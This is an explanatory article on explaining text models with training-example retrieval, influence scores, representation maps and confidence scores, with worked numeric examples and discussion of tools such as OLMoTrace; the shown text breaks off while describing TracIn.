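# Explaining text models with training examples, low-dimensional maps and confidence scores

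## Three uncommon ways to explain a text model

A text model is a program that takes text as input and processes it in ways learned from examples, rather than by rules a person wrote. Some text models are classifiers, which sort texts into fixed categories such as spam and not spam. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, generate text. Almost all current models of both kinds are neural networks. Their behaviour depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell from reading the weights why a particular text produced a particular output. Researchers in explainability, or interpretability, look for ways to make these reasons clearer.

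The best-known way to explain a text model is feature attribution, which scores each input word (a feature) for its share in the output and highlights words accordingly. Three other methods are much rarer in the research literature. A developer can look up the training examples linked to the output, draw the model's internal representations as a two- or three-dimensional map, or report a confidence score, which is a number meant to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. All three give information that highlighted words leave out. For instance, *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) criticizes feature attribution for leaving out the training data, a key basis of any output.

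### One film review inside a classifier

Suppose a classifier that labels film reviews positive or negative is given the line "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy". The line comes from a public collection of review sentences, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses it to compare explanation methods. In the paper's invented example, the model gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.91. The numbers in the following steps are also invented, chosen to produce the same figure.

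The program first splits the review into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each token. The layers of the network combine and transform these lists into one list for the whole review, called its representation or hidden state. A real representation has hundreds or thousands of numbers, but suppose this one has three, (2, 1, −1).

The last layer turns the representation into one score per label, called a logit. For each label, it multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results. With weights of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 for "positive", the logit is 1.2 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.5. With weights of −0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 for "negative", it is −1.0 + 0.4 − 0.2 = −0.8. Logits can be negative or greater than 1, so they are not probabilities. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power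 of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

$$p(\text{positive}) = \frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5} + e^{-0.8}} \approx \frac{4.48}{4.48 + 0.45} \approx 0.91$$

"Negative" gets the remaining 0.09, and the classifier outputs the label with the higher probability.

A neural text classifier ends with a sum as simple as an older classifier's, but it is harder to explain because the inputs to that sum come out of training and have no names. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) works through an older classifier that describes a review by six features designed by people, including the number of positive words, the number of negative words and whether the word "no" occurs. Each positive word adds 2.5 to the logit and each negative word subtracts 5.0. The sample review gets a logit of 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 for "positive", and anyone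 can trace that result back through the sum.

A large language model differs from a text classifier mainly in what it predicts. Jurafsky and Martin describe next-word prediction as classification with every word as a class. The model picks one token, adds it to the text and predicts again. One answer therefore contains many predictions, each with its own representation and probabilities.

Both kinds of model learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output was. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For the comedy review, the loss is −ln 0.91, or about 0.09, if "positive" is correct, and −ln 0.09, or about 2.4, if "negative" is correct. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases. When "positive" is correct, the gradient for the weight of 0.6 in the example is about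 −0.18, so raising that weight by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.0018. In training, the program computes the gradient on a few examples, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Each training example therefore affects the weights, so it makes sense to ask which examples influenced an output.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computed or learned, regardless of how convincing it looks. Computing an explanation directly from the model doesn't guarantee that it is faithful, and Madsen and colleagues point to methods for which it turned out not to be. They also note that an explanation people can use is never a complete account of the model, because people want one or two causes out of a very large number. In their survey of the field, *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, Calderon and Reichart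 (2024) warn most of all about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful, since people may act on them.

### What each explanation would display

For the comedy review, an explanation by training examples would put other reviews on the screen. Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing*, define the approach as finding and presenting other texts, usually from the labelled data, that are similar in meaning to the input. Madsen and colleagues give an invented display with two of them:

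- "a delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy", with a score of 3.82
- "loud and thoroughly obnoxious comedy", with a score of −1.51

These are influence scores, which estimate how the loss on the comedy review would change if the training example were removed. The positive score means that the loss would go up, so the first review supports the output. The second works against it. A simpler display would list the nearest neighbours, the training reviews whose vectors lie closest to that of the comedy review, with distances in place of influence scores. Both displays are meant to show which training data led to this output, but a list of neighbours does so only indirectly, because a training review can be very similar to the input and still have had little effect on the weights. Madsen and colleagues mention two practical uses: finding training examples with wrong labels and finding accidental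 patterns in the data, where an influential example shares only that pattern with the input.

A map shows how the model arranges texts, and the comedy review would be one dot among hundreds or thousands. Each dot is a text, its colour might show the label, and its position comes from reducing the model's representation of the text to two or three coordinates. If the classifier separates the labels well, the comedy review should lie among other positive reviews. Brath, Keim and colleagues (2023) write in *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models* that people use such plots to see whether inputs with similar meanings have similar representations inside the model. They also warn that people misunderstand what they can infer from a visualisation. Such misunderstandings can easily arise with maps because they distort distances.

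The confidence score, such as "positive, 91%", is the shortest of the three explanations. It shows how sure the model is but gives no reason, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the label is right. Another line in the example by Madsen and colleagues is "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", a negative review to which the model gives only 0.18 for "negative", so it wrongly labels the review positive with 82% confidence. Confidence can even be high on meaningless input. A developer who finds this mistake can start with the score, and the other two displays might help with the next step by showing which training reviews pulled the prediction towards "positive" or whether the review lies in a region where the two labels mix.

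Brath and colleagues describe LIT, an interactive tool that shows several of these explanations together. It places a map of representations next to a bar chart of class probabilities and a view of the highlighted input. Selecting something in one view updates the others.

### How often researchers use them

The most direct count is in *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (Shen and Huang, 2021). It covers 218 papers from 2015 to 2020 on explanation in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies text models, and sorts them into 12 groups by the form their explanations take. A paper with two forms counted as half a paper for each. Feature attribution made up 43.99% of the total, or about 96 papers. Training examples made up 3.86% (about eight papers), "projection space" (maps) 3.82% (also about eight) and confidence scores 1.18% (between two and three).

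These shares probably understate how often people draw maps or print probabilities. Shen and Huang searched titles and abstracts for words such as "explain" and "interpretation" and then followed citations, and a paper on making probabilities more accurate may contain no such words. The count does show that few researchers offered training examples, maps or probabilities as explanations. For training examples, the computation required was part of the reason. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* reports that calculating influence, even approximately, could take a prohibitive amount of computation.

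Shen and Huang then compared the 12 forms with what users want to know. They took the XAI Question Bank, a list of 43 questions about AI systems that other researchers had compiled, partly from interviews with designers at IBM. A form matched a question if some paper in the collection had used it to answer a similar one. Training examples matched more than ten questions, including these:

- What kind of data does the system learn from?
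- Why or how is this instance given this prediction?
- What kind of instance gets this prediction?
- What kind of mistake is the system likely to make?

Confidence scores matched five questions. Two are about how accurate or reliable the predictions are and when the system is likely to be wrong. The other three are about what the system would predict for a changed or different input, and one can answer them by changing the text and reading the new probability. In one of the invented examples by Madsen and colleagues, the probability for the comedy review drops from 0.91 to 0.11 when "best and most" becomes "worst and least".

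Maps didn't match any question. Shen and Huang found the same for probing, which trains a small classifier on a representation to test what information the representation holds. They suggest that researchers developed probing for practitioners, not lay users, and that seems the most likely reason for maps too. None of the three forms matched questions about why the model chose one answer instead of another, the kind of question that gave the paper its title.

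A match means only that someone had tried to answer such a question in this way, not that the answer was good. For confidence scores, that doubt is serious. "How reliable are the predictions?" is a question about many reviews, and the 91% on one review helps to answer it only if predictions with that score are right about 91% of the time.

Later surveys are larger but use other categories. Calderon and Reichart used a language model to filter 14,676 papers down to 2,009 from 2015 to 2024 and assign each to one type of method. No type covers training examples or confidence scores, and the closest to a map is clustering, the automatic grouping of texts or representations, which the survey discusses together with probing. Its percentages therefore cannot be compared directly with those of Shen and Huang. The survey is more useful for showing trends within NLP, where feature attribution fell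 from about 45% of papers in 2017 to about 30% in 2024, while natural-language explanations, in which the model writes out reasons for its own answer, rose from about 10% to about 25%. Calderon and Reichart worry about the rapid adoption of these explanations because researchers still dispute whether they are faithful.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) provide a newer count for training examples in *Position*. They used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three machine learning conferences, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Between 2% and 3% were primarily about data attribution, which means tracing outputs back to training data. A smaller check on the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading NLP conference, found 3.6% for data attribution and 8.9% for feature attribution. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's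 internal parts compute, accounted for 26.8%. None of the questions covered maps or confidence scores.

So the share of papers that use training examples as explanations has stayed at a few percent under quite different ways of counting (it was 3 out of 50 in the survey by Danilevsky and colleagues). Highlighted words, however, no longer dominate new research as they did in 2020. They may still dominate in practice. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed about a recent project, 70.6% had used feature attribution and 8.8% data attribution.

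### What access each method needs

The choice among the three explanations depends on what a person has access to. The developer of the film-review classifier has the training reviews, the weights and the outputs. Someone who uses a large language model through a company's website usually has only the outputs, and Brath and colleagues note that the training data of such models are often not open to outsiders. Madsen and colleagues sort explanation methods by the information they require, and those that estimate influence are among the more demanding. They require the training data and access to the model's internals, such as gradients, and one of them also requires copies of the model saved during training.

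| Method | Training data? | Weights? | Are outputs alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, by the model's own representations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nearest neighbours, by a separate embedding model (one that turns texts into vectors for comparison) | Yes | No | No |
| Influence scores | Yes | Yes | No |
| Map of representations | No, any set of texts will do | Yes | No |
| Confidence score | No | No | Yes, if they include probabilities or a stated confidence |

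## Finding training examples similar to the input

The simplest explanation by training examples is a list of the input's nearest neighbours. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure. After training, a program runs every training text through the model once and stores each text's representation. For a new text, the program computes its representation, finds the k closest stored ones and returns the corresponding training texts with their labels and distances. This takes little compute because it requires no gradients or further training. But every step involves a choice, and a bad choice can fill the list with examples that have little to do with the input.

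### Choosing what to compare

To learn about the model, a developer should normally compare the model's own representations. Two reviews are then close only if the model represents them similarly, whatever their wording. A separate embedding model works without access to the classifier's weights, but it may measure similarity differently. It might place two reviews together because both are about comedies, while the classifier places them far apart because one is positive and the other negative.

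Word overlap requires no neural network at all. BM25, a long-established search formula, adds up a weight for each query word that a document contains:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{w} \text{idf}(w)\,\frac{f_w\,(k_1+1)}{f_w + k_1\,(1-b+b\,\ell/\bar{\ell})}$$

Here $f_w$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the document, $\ell$ is the document's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ are often set near 1.5 and 0.75 ($k_1$ is unrelated to the number of neighbours k). The factor idf is larger for rarer words. If n of N documents contain the word, a common version is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)). The fraction limits how much repeating a word can raise the score. With $k_1$ = 1.5, in a document of average length, it is 1 for one occurrence, 1.43 for two, and never more than 2.5.

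Suppose 20 of 10,000 training reviews contain "unpredictable", 500 contain "comedy" and 9,000 contain "and". The idf weights are about 6.2, 3.0 and 0.1. For the query "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", the review "a delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy" scores 6.2 + 3.0 = 9.2 if it is of average length. "Loud and thoroughly obnoxious comedy" scores 3.0 + 0.1 = 3.1. The review "a riotously funny film" scores 0, although it means much the same as the query.

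A stricter form of word overlap for large language models is to search the training data for passages that match the output word for word. This finds copied text but misses paraphrases. OLMoTrace, discussed below, is the best-known tool of this kind.

### Turning each text into one vector

Most networks compute a vector for every token at every layer, so the developer has to pick a layer and combine its token vectors into one (pooling). For a classifier, developers usually pick the last layer before the output, because the model computes the label scores directly from it. Neighbours in that layer tend to share the predicted label but may have little else in common. Earlier layers usually keep more information about the wording and topic.

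Mean pooling averages the token vectors, and max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension. For three tokens with vectors (1, 4), (3, 0) and (2, 2), the mean is (2, 2) and the maximum is (3, 4). In a long document, averaging can obscure the one sentence that mattered. For a language model that processes text from left to right, people often use the last token's vector, because no earlier token's vector can reflect the whole text.

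The next step, centring, is easy to forget. It matters for cosine similarity, which measures whether two vectors point in the same direction. The cosine is the dot product (multiply the vectors number by number and add up the results) divided by the product of the two lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Suppose that every text has 10 in one dimension, and that another dimension holds 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. For two reviews of opposite classes,

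$$\cos\big((10,1),(10,-1)\big) = \frac{10 \cdot 10 + 1 \cdot (-1)}{\sqrt{101}\cdot\sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

So the two reviews look almost identical, even though they differ in the only informative dimension. Centring subtracts the average training vector from every vector, including that of the new text. With the same number of reviews in each class, the average is (10, 0). The two reviews become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine is −1. Their Euclidean (straight-line) distance remains 2 because centring shifts every point by the same amount.

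The 10 in this example is a dominant dimension, one whose values are so large that they outweigh the others. Centring removes it only because it is the same for every text. If it were instead 5 for short reviews and 15 for long ones, a short and a long positive review would be (−5, 1) and (5, 1) after centring, with a cosine of −24/26, or about −0.92. A long positive and a long negative review would be (5, 1) and (5, −1), with a cosine of 0.92. The nearest neighbours would then be reviews of similar length, regardless of class. Euclidean distance has the same problem (10 for the first pair, 2 for the second). Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, here 5 and 1, gives both dimensions equal weight, but it also enlarges dimensions that contain only noise, so it isn't always an improvement. A quick way to test whether a few dimensions determine the result is to repeat the search without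 the largest ones and see if most of the neighbours change.

### Choosing the distance and k, and reading the result

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are reasonable defaults. The plain dot product is risky because it can rank a long vector above a more similar one. For a query of (1, 1), an identical training vector has a dot product of 2, while (10, −1) has a dot product of 9 and ranks higher. Their cosine similarities are 1 and 0.63, which puts the identical vector first.

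A vector that ranks first for one query because of its length will rank first for many others. Researchers call a training example a hub if it is a neighbour of nearly everything. An example can also be a hub because it points in the average direction. In the centring example, a neutral review at (10, 0) has a cosine of 0.995 with every positive and negative review. Centring helps with hubs of this kind, and cosine similarity helps with hubs caused by length.

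A developer can easily detect hubs by counting how often each training example appears across many queries. With 1,000 queries, k = 10 and 10,000 training examples, each example appears once on average. An example that appears 400 times does little to explain any single output, so the developer can drop it from the display or subtract its average similarity to other texts from its score.

The right number of neighbours, k, depends on the purpose. A person can read perhaps three to ten examples, but a reliable count of the neighbours' labels needs more examples than that. In a vote between two classes, an odd k avoids ties. Fast search programs often return approximate neighbours, which is fine for browsing but adds another source of error to an explanation.

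A distance of 0.3 means nothing by itself, so it helps to compare the distances in the list with those between random pairs of training texts. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that degrees of similarity are hard to interpret, and that users are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they can't see why it counts as similar. With text, users often can't see why two examples count as similar.

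### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, went further and used the neighbours to make the prediction. They applied Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which other researchers had developed for images, to six text classification tasks. After normal training, the program saves each training example's representation at several layers and the label the model predicts for it. For a new text, it finds the 75 nearest neighbours at each of these layers and predicts from their saved labels instead of the usual softmax output. The results didn't depend much on the choice of 75.

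The networks were of two kinds common at the time: LSTMs, which read a text word by word, and convolutional networks, which scan it in short windows. Using neighbours instead of softmax hardly changed accuracy. On SST, a collection of film reviews, the LSTM's accuracy went from 86.7% to 86.6%. In the published results, accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points on any of the six tasks.

The method also gives a new measure of certainty, the conformity score, which is the share of neighbours that belong to the predicted class. The search found 75 neighbours at each of the LSTM's five layers, so each review had 375. If 300 of them are positive, a positive prediction has a conformity of 80%. Conformity is high only if the training data support the prediction in most of the layers.

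Wallace and colleagues then used conformity to improve the choice of highlighted words. A standard way to score a word is to delete it and see how far the model's confidence falls. They measured the fall in conformity instead. SST test sentences averaged 20.23 words, of which the method highlighted 5.79 using confidence and 3.65 using conformity. A third method, based on gradients, highlighted 5.32. The words no longer highlighted with conformity included "fiction" and "clash" in the sentence "an intelligent fiction about learning through cultural clash".

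Fewer highlights could mean that the method misses more, so a further test with the word "terribly" is more informative. The word sounds negative but strengthens praise in phrases such as "terribly charismatic". The researchers took positive reviews containing "great", replaced it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front. They then ranked the words in each of the 66 resulting examples from most negative (rank 1) to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.1 with gradients, 1.68 with confidence and 7.9 with conformity, so the first two methods usually ranked it as the most negative word in the sentence.

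The same approach was better at exposing shortcuts in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Some words give away the answer because of how people wrote the examples. For instance, "cat" is common in contradictions, where its average importance rank was 1.42 with conformity and 3.62 with confidence (1 is the most important word).

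Conformity may highlight nothing when a review expresses its praise in four different ways, because deleting one word leaves the neighbours much the same. Most of the evidence for the method also concerns its agreement with human judgement, which indicates plausibility more than faithfulness.

Wallace and colleagues looked at the neighbours and found no training examples that people could interpret for SST or SNLI. This is the paper's most important result for explanation by examples, though it takes up only half a sentence near the end. The neighbours predicted the label almost as accurately as softmax, so neighbours can be accurate even when a person reading them can't see what connects them to the input. These were small networks from 2018, so the finding may not carry over to current models.

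### Three checks on a similarity measure

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposes three minimum requirements for a similarity measure and tests measures against them on two image, two text and two tabular datasets.

- In the model randomization test, they ranked the training examples by similarity to an input, once with the trained model and once with a copy that had random weights. The two rankings should be nearly unrelated. If they match, the measure does not depend on what the model learned.
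- In the identical class test, the most similar training example should have the label that the model predicted for the input.
- In the identical subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two big ones and trained a model on those. The most similar example should still come from the same original class. If cats and frogs are both "animal", a cat should bring up another cat.

They repeated each test ten times, with 500 test inputs each time. The table gives the average success rates for some of the 14 measures.

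| Similarity measure | Randomization test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the raw inputs | Failed | 66.9% | 62.1% |
| Euclidean distance, last layer | Passed | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| Cosine, last layer | Passed | 88.8% | 63.6% |
| Cosine, all layers together | Failed | 87.1% | 73.8% |
| Dot product, last layer | Failed | 57.9% | 28.4% |
| Cosine of loss gradients | Passed | 99.6% | 75.3% |

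A measure that uses only the inputs always fails the randomization test, because it doesn't use the classifier. BM25 and a separate embedding model must also fail for this reason, so neither can show what the classifier learned. Cosine similarity over all hidden layers finds the right subclass more often than cosine similarity over the last one, but on some datasets its ranking was much the same when the classifier's weights were random.

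Hanawa and colleagues found that the dot product did badly because it repeatedly picked out the same few training examples, those with extremely long vectors, whatever the class of the input. Some gradient-based measures, including the standard influence score, had the same problem.

They recommend the last measure in the table, which compares the gradients of the loss on the two examples, but its near-perfect result in the class test partly follows from how it is defined. They show that, for a simple linear classifier, this measure is the product of two cosines, one between the inputs and one between the prediction errors (predicted probabilities minus the correct answer). With two classes, the cosine between the errors is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. The measure therefore uses the labels directly, and a program that discarded all neighbours with a different label would also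 pass the class test.

Hanawa and colleagues describe the two class tests as tests of plausibility. A developer looking for wrong labels may be most interested in a close neighbour from the other class, which counts as a failure in these tests. Only the randomization test concerns faithfulness, and it can rule out a measure but not show that one is faithful.

### OLMoTrace and word-for-word matches

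Storing and comparing a representation for every passage becomes very expensive when the training data run to trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in April 2025, looks for exact matches instead. It works with Olmo, Ai2's family of language models, whose training data are public. For the largest model at the time, that meant 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe the search in five steps:

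1. Find every stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A match may not run past the end of a sentence or begin or end inside a word.
2. Keep the most distinctive matches. The program multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps those with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens of the response.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each match.
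4. Merge overlapping matches and repeated documents.
5. Rank the documents by BM25, with the user's prompt and the response together as the query, and colour them by relevance.

The first step is hard because a response of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 possible stretches, and looking them all up would take 20 minutes, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), a blog post by the tool's lead developer. The tool therefore uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. For the text "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted entries begin with "cat sat…", "mat", "on the…", "sat on…", "the cat sat…" and "the mat". To look up "the cat ran", the program finds where that phrase would fit in the list, just before "the cat sat…". One of the two entries next to that place must contain the longest match,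 which here is "the cat". One search therefore finds the longest match from a given starting point.

Each search repeatedly halves the list, so searching 500 billion entries takes about 40 steps. The program runs these searches in parallel, one for each token of the response. In a test on 98 conversations, matching and retrieval took an average of 4.46 seconds per response.

The documents are often off topic because an exact match can be a stock phrase. In the developer's example, the last five words of "Celine Dion has been involved in philanthropy" may match a document about someone else. BM25 is meant to push such documents down the list, and human raters found it about as good at this as neural embedding models. Even so, GPT-4o rated only 55.1% of the top five documents as relevant. Its ratings had agreed fairly well with a human expert's (a rank correlation of 0.73).

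Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, asked the newer Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself. The model wrongly gave him a job at Anthropic and made him a co-founder of another AI company. None of the documents OLMoTrace showed were related to him. One match was "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in", from a text about another man. This was a single trial, but a user would most want to find the source of an error in answers to this kind of question.

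Exact matching also fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable, but clearly worse on snippets longer than 15 tokens. Each new name broke a long match into short ones that many documents shared.

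Ai2's claims for the tool vary. In a press release on Business Wire, Ai2 told users that they could "verify the sources behind key model outputs", and its *Olmo 3* (2025) promises that people can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". Liu and colleagues are rightly far more careful. They write that the documents should not be read as causes of the output, or even as evidence or citations for it. Hanna Hajishirzi, who leads language research at Ai2, told GeekWire, "Scientifically, we won't say this is the cause, but intuitively, it makes sense."

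A match can still help find the source of an error. One Olmo model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its main training data ended in December 2022. Liu (2025) reports in *Going beyond open data* that OLMoTrace found the false date in examples from the last stage of training, and that Ai2 removed such dates from the data for its next model. Liu doesn't report whether this fixed the error.

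In December 2025, Ai2 (2025) described OLMoTrace as a working feature of the Playground, Ai2's public chat site. An overview of open tools that Ai2 published on November 30, 2026 links to the Playground but doesn't mention OLMoTrace, so its current status is unclear. Ai2 describes a study that used infini-gram, the search engine underlying OLMoTrace, to check whether rare phrases in AI-written novels came from published books.

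### Why similarity does not show cause

Suppose a developer adds to the store a review that was never in the training data. If its representation is close to the comedy review's, the search will return it as a neighbour, even though it cannot have affected the model. The search compares finished representations and uses no information about how training produced them.

Real training examples raise the same difficulty. If the data contain ten copies of a review, all ten may appear at the top of the list, yet removing any one of them would change very little. An example that looks nothing like the input may have shifted a weight that the output depends on. The model might also have produced a common phrase without training on the documents OLMoTrace shows for it. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes all tracing after the fact as probabilistic,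 and less certain than detecting markers that someone placed in the data before training.

Even benchmarks can blur the distinction between training examples that express a fact and those that cause a language model to state it. *TRAK* (2023) describes a benchmark that is meant to test whether a method finds the examples that cause the model to state the fact. It includes only facts that the model gets right after training on a set of abstracts and not before, so some of the abstracts must have helped. But it gives credit for retrieving any abstract that expresses the fact, without checking which ones helped.

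The objection is much weaker when the classifier itself works by nearest neighbours. The neighbours then determine the label, as Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues explain in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2026). If three of five neighbours are positive and two are negative, the prediction is positive, and changing the label of one positive neighbour reverses it. The list of neighbours shows exactly what the classifier used, but they add that it may still be hard to understand when each example has hundreds or thousands of features.

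Deep k-Nearest Neighbors has this advantage only if its own predictions are used. Its neighbours don't explain the softmax output of the same network, even though the two are about equally accurate (86.7% and 86.6%). They could in theory disagree on more than a quarter of the reviews, if they made their mistakes on different ones.

The advantage is also limited to the final vote, because all the training examples shaped the representations that determine which neighbours are close. Deleting a neighbour from the store changes one vote, but retraining the network without it could move every point. Finding out how that would change the output requires an influence score or actual retraining.

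## Estimating which training examples influenced the output

Leave-one-out retraining measures a training example's real effect on an output. A developer removes one review from the training set, retrains the classifier and checks the loss on the output being explained. If the loss rises from 0.09 to 0.12, the review supported that output. Each run tests only one review, so 10,000 reviews at ten minutes per run would take 69 days. For a large language model, even one extra training run is usually too expensive.

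Influence functions estimate how removing a training example would change the loss on an output, without retraining the model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. The method uses calculus to find the rate at which the loss changes when the example's weight in training changes by a tiny amount. Extending this rate to the example's full weight gives the estimate for removal.

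### Deriving the influence score

Let θ be all the model's weights, L(z, θ) the loss on an example z, and n the number of training examples.

1. Training looks for the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss R(θ) over the training data. At the minimum, the gradient ∇R(θ̂) is zero.
2. Give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ) instead. Setting ε = −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which is the same as removing it.
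3. The new minimum lies at θ̂ + Δ, and the gradient is zero there too: ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
4. If Δ is small, the first term is about HΔ. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The second term is about ε∇L(z, θ̂). Solving for Δ gives −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), and with ε = −1/n this becomes (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂).
5. The loss on the explained output x changes by about its own gradient times this shift.

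$$\text{influence}(z, x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(x,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The training gradient on the right is large when the model still gets z wrong, so outliers and mislabelled examples tend to have large scores. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training data constrain each weight. If many reviews constrain one weight (curvature 1) and only a few rare ones constrain another (curvature 0.01), the same gradient moves the second weight 100 times as far. The gradient on the left measures how much the output depends on the weights that moved.

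With this formula, a positive score means that z supports the output, but papers differ on the sign. Koh and Liang define influence as the effect of adding weight to z, which reverses the sign, and they leave out the factor 1/n. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the same sign as this formula. To interpret a list of scores, you need to know whether positive means "supports" or "raises the loss".

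### A worked example with three numbers

For example, a model might consist of a single number θ and be trained on the values 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a value v is half the squared error, ½(θ − v)², so the best fit is the mean, 3. The gradient is θ − v, and the Hessian is 1.

For the value 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3. Removing it shifts the fit by an estimated ⅓ × (−3) = −1, from 3 to 2. The actual new fit is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5.

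Now suppose that the test value is 2. The loss is ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5 and its gradient is 1, so the influence score of the 6 is ⅓ × 1 × (−3) = −1. Removing the 6 actually lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.125, a change of −0.375. The estimated fall is larger than the loss itself, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative. The formula moves the fit too little, but it also treats the test loss as a straight line, whereas the real curve flattens out as the fit approaches 2 and rises again below 2.

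| Removed value | Real new fit | Estimated new fit | Real change in loss | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.67 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.33 | 0.625 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.375 | −1 |

The scores put the three values in the right order, from most supportive to most opposed. Sorting by size regardless of sign would put the 6 first, although removing the 1 has four times the effect of removing the 6. The example also shows that influence differs from similarity. The 2 is identical to the test value and so is its nearest neighbour, but the 1 supports the output more because it does more to offset the 6.

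In a large dataset, removing one example changes the fit much less, and the estimate is more accurate. Removing a value v from n values shifts the mean by (θ̂ − v)/(n − 1), while the formula gives (θ̂ − v)/n, so the estimated shift is a third too small with three values and 0.01% too small with 10,000. The error from the straight-line approximation shrinks even faster because it depends on the square of the shift. If 10,000 values have a mean of 3, removing a 6 changes the test loss by −0.000299985, and the estimate is −0.0003.

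Koh and Liang found a similarly close match between estimated and real changes for logistic regression, a single-layer classifier, on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential images. In that test they continued training from the existing weights after removing each image, and the result is easier to predict than that of training from scratch.

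Koh and Liang also used influence scores to find the cause of an error. They trained a classifier to predict which of about 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the training data. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the classifier misjudged many children in the test data. The cause was not clear from the classifier's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one of these errors, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

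### Cheaper versions for large models

A model with 100 million weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁶ entries, about 40 petabytes of data, so nobody computes it in full. Koh and Liang use iterative solvers, which find the product of the inverse Hessian and the output's gradient without writing out the matrix. They do this once per output, then take the dot product of the result with each training example's gradient. But Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the solver LiSSA often takes thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Computing a gradient for every training sequence would also take as much computation as training the model.

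The simplest shortcut is gradient similarity, which replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, leaving the dot product of the training and test gradients. When Koh and Liang tried it on a classifier that distinguishes the digits 1 and 7, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model classify a test image of a 7, although many actually hurt. Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of the gradients, which stops examples with very large gradients from dominating but no longer estimates a change in loss.

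TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up gradient similarities over the course of training. When the program takes a training step on z with step size η, the loss on x falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. Since nobody saves the model after every step, TracIn uses a few saved copies, called checkpoints:

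$$\text{TracIn}(z, x) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)^{\top}\,\nabla L(x,\theta_t)$$

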